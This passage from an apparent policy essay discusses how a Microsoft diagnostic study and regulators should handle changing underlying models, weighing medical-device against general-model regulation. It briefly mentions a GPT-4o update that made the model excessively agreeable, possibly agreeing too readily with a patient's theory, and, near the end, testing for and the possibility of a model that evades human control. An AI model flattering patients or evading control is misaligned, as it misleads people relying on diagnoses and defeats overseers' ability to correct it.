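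Neither Сизов nor EconoTimes says which underlying model the Microsoft study will use or whether it will stay fixed, and EconoTimes adds that Microsoft gave no start date. If the study began with GPT-5.5 and switched to a newer model halfway through, its overall accuracy would describe a mixture of two systems that no hospital could buy. Microsoft could avoid this by using one dated version of the model for the whole study.

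A fixed version has its own drawback, because OpenAI may replace or withdraw the model before the researchers have enrolled the patients, graded the cases and published. A hospital reading the results would then need to know how far they apply to the model's replacement. Microsoft could plan for that by randomly assigning a smaller group of patients, near the end of the study, to either the old or the new version. That would give an estimate of how much of the clinical evidence still holds after a change of model, which would be more useful than another accuracy score.

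### Regulating the product and the general model

Some people would prefer a single regulator to deal with all this. The argument for leaving it to medical regulators is that they know how the system will be used. A device reviewer knows that it will advise on chest pain, can ask for results from patients with chest pain, and receives reports of deaths. A rule about general-purpose models cannot distinguish a harmless change in how a model responds from one that makes it miss heart attacks.

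But a medical regulator reviews one product at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. If a similar update reached a diagnostic panel, the model might agree too readily with a patient's theory of the illness. Fifty medical products built on the same model could develop the fault on the same day, and fifty manufacturers might each spend weeks finding it. Only the model's developer could fix it for all of them. Medical regulators also have no authority over GPT-5's use outside medicine, where restricting MAI-DxO's panel to a few actions offers no protection.

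Regulating only the general model would also fail, because a safe general model can still be part of a bad medical device. OpenAI can test a model for help with weapons or for attempts to escape human control, but it does not know Microsoft's stopping threshold, and its tests would have missed how differently GPT-5.5 behaves inside the panel.

The objection to having both sets of rules is cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of general models, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Two sets of rules could duplicate work, but they need not if the developer tests the general model once and every device maker can reuse the results. Microsoft would then have to test only the combination. The EU's requirement that developers inform the companies building on their models is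 a start, but a description of a model's limits is much less useful than advance notice that the model will change.

The two kinds of regulation can also interfere with each other. The June order against Anthropic targeted general models, but it would also have stopped any hospital product running on them, however well that product had performed. Officials who restrict a model for security reasons could let hospitals keep using a tested version through a narrow, logged interface for a few months. That would be reasonable if the danger is that outsiders might misuse the model, but not if someone has stolen its weights or the model has begun to evade control.
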